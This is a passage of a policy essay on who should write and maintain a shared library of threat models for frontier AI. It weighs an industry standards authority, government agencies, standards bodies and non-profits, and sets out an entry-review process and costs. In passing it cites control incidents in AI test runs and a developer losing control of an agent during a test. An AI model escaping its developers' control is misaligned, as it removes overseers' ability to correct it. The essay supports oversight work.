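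A threat model could set different expiry dates for different claims. "An amateur gets stuck in the middle of the attack" might expire after three months, and "these hospitals share one supplier" after two years. Once a claim expired without being renewed, developers could no longer rely on it to justify a release. The mortgage stress test that regulators never updated shows the danger of having no such rule.

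Reviews take expert time, which may be scarce when a review is due. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that may involve thousands of simulations. On that schedule, people may renew old assumptions without much thought. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare this year's results with last year's, although developers could run the old and new versions side by side once.

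Expiry dates are more useful for catching claims that have become false than for finding paths that nobody wrote down, because a team that forgot the supplier in January can forget it again in April. Developers could reduce this risk by giving the review to people who didn't write the original threat model and asking them to make their own list of paths before reading it.

### Remedy 5: near-miss reports that trigger a revision

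The strongest evidence for any of the five remedies comes from July, when one company's report led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days. Anthropic wasn't following a rule when it checked. A formal version would require every participating developer to check for similar problems after any report of a control incident or near-miss. The people who write the common threat model would then have to add the new path or explain why they hadn't.

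Pooling reports helps because such events are rare. Anthropic's incidents involved six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 similar tests would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one incident, and five such developers would together have a 65% chance. These estimates treat every run as equally likely to produce an incident, but four of the six affected runs came from the same scenario, so a developer that never used it might have seen no incidents even with many more runs.

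Reports also need enough detail for others to use them. SC Media recommends that testing contracts let customers find out later whether a faulty configuration affected their tests. This requires testers to record which version of the environment each run used. A threat-model library could similarly record which developers relied on each version of a scenario, so that everyone affected by a correction would hear about it. Participants at NIST's May workshop recommended common formats and consistent terms for incident reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST also plans a community to exchange lessons and inform future guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

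Companies have reason to stay quiet, since a report can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and extra work. The October practices make sharing near-misses voluntary, and Google confirmed its May incidents only in September. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, distinguishes continuing exchanges among developers, researchers and governments from formal reports to an authority. Developers could use the exchanges to warn each other within days, while lawyers prepare the formal report.

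A threat model that changed only after near-misses would gradually come to cover mainly accidents like last summer's. Test environments produce thousands of runs and detailed logs, so a near-miss there leaves evidence. A group planning a biological attack reports nothing, and its first visible attempt might be the catastrophe. To anticipate threats like that, developers would have to rely on drafting threat models separately and having outsiders challenge them.

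## Who should write and maintain a shared library of threat models?

A threat-model library (a maintained, versioned collection of threat scenarios and reference adversaries open to several developers) would need a permanent staff. After a near-miss, for example, someone would have to decide whether the shared threat model needs to change, make the change, and tell every developer that relied on the old version. Nobody has this job today, but in 2026 companies, governments and lawmakers proposed several bodies that could employ people to do it. Most of the proposals concern testing or auditing AI models, but testers also need to know which attacks to test for.

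### What the job requires

The hospital case suggests seven things to look for in the library's author:

- Access to secret threat information. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are planning to attack hospitals and where earlier attempts failed.
- Knowledge of models. The author has to notice when amateurs no longer get stuck in the middle of an attack.
- Independence. A developer with weak safeguards benefits if the author describes poorer, less persistent criminals.
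- Speed. Claims about what AI can't do may need checking every few months.
- Authority. Developers need a reason to use an entry that makes it harder to release a model.
- Stable funding. Companies might go on citing a library for years after its staff had left.
- Openness to small and foreign developers. They have the least expertise of their own, and attackers can use their models too.

Some of these requirements conflict. The people who know most about models usually work for the companies that make them, and an author who has read classified intelligence can't share all of it with a start-up in another country.

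### The authority that three developers are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would vet the most capable models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

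Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. In early December it still appeared to be a plan. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House announced deadlines for each company's own controls and auditors when officials met the three companies and other signatories of its September accord on December 3.

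The companies originally wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order for a public-private body stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's story. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors get certified. Nobody has reported that it would write threat models, but it could hardly avoid doing so, because a standard for a cyber test has to specify whether the attackers are five amateurs or a state intelligence service. If the Authority left that open, two companies could follow the same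 standard and test for different things.

It would probably know more about models than any other candidate. The working group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's AI testing centre, which shows how hard it is to find an expert with no ties to developers or government.

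The Authority would be weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm can't simply keep selling shares to the public. But an AI company that left the Authority could keep selling its model unless a law or its customers required membership. Stan notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

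Without such powers, the Authority might have the same problem as the Frontier Model Forum, which has several of the same members and has twice put off defining "significant" uplift. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating a new organisation. But the Authority might do better than the Forum, because an auditor can't certify a company against a standard that leaves the key word undefined.

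### Could the founders keep competitors out?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere has since shown some support for guardrails by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. The ten companies that signed it promise to develop and follow common technical standards.

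The Authority would decide which models need an evaluation. The working group expects to leave Meta and many developers of downloadable models out of the first round, though the standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough. These developers could benefit at first by avoiding the cost of evaluations, but they would have no obvious say in standards that might later apply to them.

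The hospital example shows how much a competitor could lose from a technical choice in a library entry. Suppose the limit on added harm is $30 million a year, and a company releases a model's weights, so that users can remove its safeguards. The model adds $60 million of harm compared with older tools, which is over the limit, but only $20 million compared with AI models that are already available. If developers that keep their best models on their own servers chose older tools as the baseline, they would shut out a competitor that releases its weights. They might also be right to choose that baseline, since a fixed one stops harm from building up one release at a time. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they chose it to prevent harm or to exclude a competitor.

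Competitors in the United States may write a safety standard together, but they take a legal risk if they recruit people to vote their way. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires inside a building, recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading manufacturer could be liable under antitrust law, even though the association had followed its own voting rules.

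An open process would reduce this risk. The Authority could publish its reasons for choosing a baseline, give votes to other developers and hospitals, and let somebody outside the founding companies hear appeals. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". He was talking about lobbying for regulation, but companies that write the rules themselves would face the same suspicion.

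### What government agencies could do better

Governments have intelligence reports and can require companies to use the resulting threat models. In the United States, the obvious author is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre at the standards agency NIST. OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI in a June blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Some members of the Authority's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. Writing threat scenarios takes much less computing power than testing models, so CAISI might find it easier to manage a library than a full testing programme.

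CAISI's leadership has been less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in August, three months after his appointment, according to Capacity's *Global AI leadership shakeup*. One resignation need not disrupt a library, but frequent changes in leadership make it harder to review the library on schedule. Politicians can also change the terms a government library uses. In September, an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A common vocabulary would be less useful abroad if one government changed the name of its main subject.

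Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. Political control is also a reasonable concern for a threat library, because an administration that wanted fewer delays could describe weaker attackers, and one that disliked a company could add scenarios that only that company would fail. The dispute over the attackers in the nuclear design basis threat shows that a government author also has to withstand pressure from industry.

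A government might also publish too little. The White House discussed a framework for evaluating models' cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist thinks there isn't much to hide yet, and that the government could benefit from keeping early knowledge of cyber capabilities to itself. That may be true of test results, but a small developer needs a description of the attackers it has to defend against.

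### A hazard scale for AI models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give the job to many agencies. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

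The proposal is modeled on two existing scales. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that works with Ebola has to follow the rules for the highest biosafety level, whatever its managers think of the danger.

A hazard scale assigns an AI model a level but leaves out the reasoning behind it, so it can't replace a threat model. Suppose level 2 requires monitoring and level 3 requires identity checks. To place an AI model that helps five amateurs lock a hospital's records, the agencies would still have to decide how skilled the amateurs are, how well the hospital defends itself and how much harm counts as level 3. They could start a library by writing these decisions down. Without that record, companies would argue about each AI model's level, and nobody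 could check whether two similar ones had been treated the same way.

The comparison with biology also has limits. Unlike a stored virus, an AI model may become more dangerous when its developer connects it to new tools, so the agencies would have to rate it again after a major change.

The proposal would also place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. The examiners would see which scenarios a company had considered and dropped. If they could pass on what they learned, no other candidate for writing the library would have such a direct way to find omissions.

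### Authors in Britain, Europe and elsewhere

The UK's AI Security Institute already builds simulated networks, runs studies with novices and has access to government intelligence, so it could probably write the hospital entry sooner than most other public bodies. But its access to models depends on companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy. Another gap is that nobody has defined the harms and the acceptable risks, and a library would need both definitions.

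Britain also has few frontier developers, so most users of a British library would be foreign companies. The government wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). If other members agreed to use the same scenarios, the institute would gain some of the authority it lacks.

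The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, wherever the provider has its headquarters. It could ask every signatory of the code of practice to assess the same hospital scenario. It has less access to secret information, because EU countries keep most of their intelligence work at the national level.

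If each government wrote its own library, developers would have several reference scenarios for the same attack. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* describes standards efforts as a "cacophony", with separate work by the EU, the United States, the G7 and a United Nations panel. The Paris call could reduce the overlap. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that its signatories include six countries and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but not the American or Chinese governments, Google or Meta. The article also says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

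### Formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, set standards by a vote of national delegations. A standard usually takes about three years. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double seven or eight times while the committee worked on the hospital scenario. ISO normally reviews a published standard only every five years.

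The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could give a library more legal force. When the European Commission accepts one of their standards for a law, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. But CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, so they would struggle to maintain scenarios that need attention every quarter.

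They could still standardise the parts that change slowly, such as the fields in an entry, the rules for numbering versions and the meaning of "novice". Somebody else could then update the contents without changing the format. Such a standard would also let a library in the United States include a hospital scenario from Britain.

### What the CVE funding scare showed

MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK and ATLAS, has more experience of this sort of work than any other candidate. It also runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known software flaws. A hospital and its supplier can use a CVE number to be sure they mean the same flaw.

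MITRE shares the job of numbering software flaws with hundreds of software companies, researchers and national agencies, which each cover their own area under common rules. This makes the system fast, though a company has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to number a flaw in its own product. People who disagree with a decision can appeal to an organisation higher up. An AI library could let developers submit scenarios in the same way, but it should probably not let them approve or reject scenarios about their own models.

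Security teams around the world depended on CVE, a public list of software vulnerabilities, but one American agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), paid for it. In April 2025 MITRE, which runs the list, warned that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last minute, for 11 months. Members of CVE's board announced a separate foundation to make the programme less dependent on a single government, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database the next month.

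MITRE was independent of the software industry and still nearly lost the programme. An independent AI library would need several funders, none paying so much that the library would close if they left. It could also keep a year's costs in reserve and let other organisations copy the public entries, so that one of them could take over if the maintainer closed. The restricted entries would be harder to hand over, because the new maintainer's staff would need security clearances.

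A fusion centre would be another mixed arrangement. American states set up such centres after the September 11 attacks so that local police and federal agencies could combine what they knew. A fusion centre for AI threats could bring intelligence analysts together with safety staff from several developers. The analysts might know that a criminal group was looking for a way into a hospital supplier, and the developers might notice accounts asking about that supplier's software, but neither would see the whole attack path alone. In 2012, however, a US Senate inquiry found that many of the state centres' reports were late, poor or unrelated to terrorism. Bringing experts together doesn't guarantee useful reports, so a fusion centre would probably work better as a source for the library than as its editor.

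The table compares the main types of author. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and a particular organisation could do better or worse than the rating for its type.

| Requirement | Industry authority | Government agency | Formal standards body | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret threat information | Only through briefings | Strong | Little | Possible with cleared staff |
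| Knowledge of models | Strong | Good if companies give access | Depends on who joins the committee | Depends on access |
| Independence | Weak | Good from companies, weaker from politicians | Moderate | Good, unless one funder dominates |
| Speed | Probably good | Uneven | Poor | Good |
| Authority | Voluntary so far | Strong if a law supports it | Strong if a law refers to the standard | Weak by itself |
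| Stable funding | Depends on the members | Depends on yearly budgets | Fairly good | Uncertain |
| Openness | Disputed | Limited for restricted entries | Good on paper, slow and costly in practice | Good for public entries |

No type of organization does well on every row. The independent non-profit is weak on money and authority, but others could supply both. An industry authority's lack of independence would be harder to fix, because its knowledge and money come from the companies whose models it would judge.

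### How an entry would enter and leave the library

Suppose an insurer notices that hundreds of hospitals use the same software supplier, and that the library covers only attacks on single hospitals. The table shows how the insurer's proposal to fill this gap would move through the library's process. The deadlines are invented.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens to the supplier scenario | Deadline |
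|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The insurer | Describes the attackers, the route, the harm and the evidence in two pages | None |
| First answer | The library's editors | Accept it for review, merge it with another entry, or reject it with a written reason | 2 weeks |
| Outside review | Experts on hospitals, AI models and criminal groups | Check each step and record disagreements as a range | 6 weeks |
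| Security check | Government officials | Add secret information and mark what the public version must leave out | 6 weeks |
| Release | The editors | Publish version 1.0 and send the restricted version to approved users | At once |
| Revision | The editors, after an expiry date or a near-miss | Renew, change or remove each claim | Every 3 months for claims about AI, every 2 years for the supplier |
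| Withdrawal | The editors, after a second review | Mark the entry as withdrawn, give the reason and tell its users | 48 hours if it is dangerous or badly wrong |

Rejected proposals should stay on a list that reviewers can see. Otherwise, an editor could quietly drop a scenario that embarrassed a developer, and the next person to think of it would have to start again. Developers could correct factual mistakes about their models during the review, but they wouldn't vote on whether to include a scenario. Reviewers should declare who pays them.

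The public version could describe an attack by skilled criminals on a supplier of hospital software, with harm in the billions of dollars and the tools of a particular year as the baseline. It would also list what the scenario leaves out. The restricted version would add the weakness the criminals use, the layout of the simulated network and the test questions. Both would carry the same version number, so an outsider could confirm, without reading the restricted entry, that two developers had used the same one.

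Small and foreign developers might fail the background checks for restricted entries. The library's maintainers could let an approved evaluator run the restricted test for them and report only the result. A company in Seoul or Toronto would learn whether its model failed the supplier scenario, though if it did, the company might need more help to find out why. Some governments would refuse to allow even this for companies in rival countries, so those companies would have only the public version.

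Version numbers need to distinguish minor changes from major ones. If the editors corrected a spelling mistake, version 1.0 could become 1.1. If they changed the baseline from older tools to existing AI models, it should become 2.0, because the same model could get a different result under each version.

A withdrawn entry should keep its number and carry a notice, as rejected CVE records do. If it disappeared, a regulator reading an old safety report couldn't tell what the company had tested. Some notices would also need to tell developers whether to repeat a test, add a margin or wait for a new version. When central banks learned that a study behind their climate scenarios was unreliable, users had to work out for themselves what to do with the current edition.

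### What the library would cost

Hassabis argues that most of the money for a standards body would have to come from industry, since it would need top technical staff and computing power for large-scale testing. A library wouldn't run the tests itself, so it would need much less. Suppose that it has 40 entries, that each needs four short checks of 20 hours and one full review of 100 hours a year, and that the staff add ten new entries a year at 400 hours each. The work comes to

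40 × (4 × 20 + 100) + 10 × 400 = 11,200 hours a year.

The work would take about seven full-time experts, each working 1,600 hours a year. At $200 an hour, they would cost $2.24 million a year, and the AI Safety Fund's $12 million would pay for about five years. These staffing and pay figures are invented, and secure offices, management and outside reviewers would add to the cost, perhaps doubling it. But even $5 million a year is small enough for two or three governments or foundations to share. Industry funding is therefore much easier to justify for testing than for writing the scenarios.

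### One author or several?

It is simpler for one organisation to write the library. Developers know whom to ask, the entries use the same terms, and nobody has to negotiate the wording. A single author is also easier to hold responsible for an omission. But every developer who uses the library would inherit that organisation's blind spots, and a funding crisis there could stop all the work.

California has published the most detailed recent plan for dividing this work between government and independent organisations. Under recommendations from November 2026, the state would set mandatory baseline standards instead of letting companies set their own (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Licensed independent organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. If the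 state ordered an emergency shutdown, its Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update the safety guidance (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, 2026). The plan needs the legislature's approval.

For the hospital case, California might require companies to test whether amateurs can carry out ransomware attacks, while a licensed organisation builds the simulated network. If each licensed organisation built a different network, the results would not be comparable. The state would have to either specify the scenario in some detail or require the organisations to use a shared one, which a library would provide.

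Federal law could disrupt this arrangement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and review each large developer. The bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. It would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. It wouldn't require smaller companies to use a shared library, though they still could.

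Aviation offers a reason to separate the people who collect near-miss reports from those who punish companies. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, which the aviation regulator funds. Pilots who might hesitate to report a mistake to the regulator can report it to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lesson. Similarly, an AI developer that lost control of an agent during a test might be more willing to tell a library's editors than a prosecutor. This arrangement couldn't replace mandatory reports of serious incidents, and the editors would need a clear rule about when to pass a report on.

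The most promising arrangement is for an independent non-profit to write the library. Developers, hospitals, insurers and researchers would propose scenarios, and intelligence agencies would check them and add classified information. Formal standards bodies would maintain the format. A regulator would decide which scenarios are compulsory and how much added harm is acceptable, because those are political choices. The industry's planned Authority could write test procedures and certify auditors, where its technical knowledge would be most useful, but it would not choose which attackers the library covers.

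Dividing the work makes it slower. Under the deadlines in the earlier table, the supplier scenario would take 14 weeks from proposal to release, while a single author might finish it in three. At the doubling rate used earlier, the cyber tasks that AI can complete would get about 60% longer in 14 weeks and about 11% longer in three. The editors could reduce the delay by publishing a provisional entry within days, labelled as unreviewed. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to notify the Department of Commerce of an imminent risk within 72 hours, and the department could pass the report to the library at once.

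Shared responsibility also makes it easier for each organisation to assume that another has noticed a problem. If the intelligence agencies and the editors each expected the other to point out the hospitals' common supplier, the entry might never appear. One organisation should therefore have to sign each release and answer for any omissions. The editors are the natural choice because they see every proposal, but they would need the right to say publicly when an agency or a developer had refused to give them information.

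Someone needs to write the first version without waiting for governments and companies to settle these questions. Under the White House accord, signatories aim to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and have promised minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Unless somebody offers a common set of scenarios before then, each auditor will probably start with whatever threat model its client has already written.
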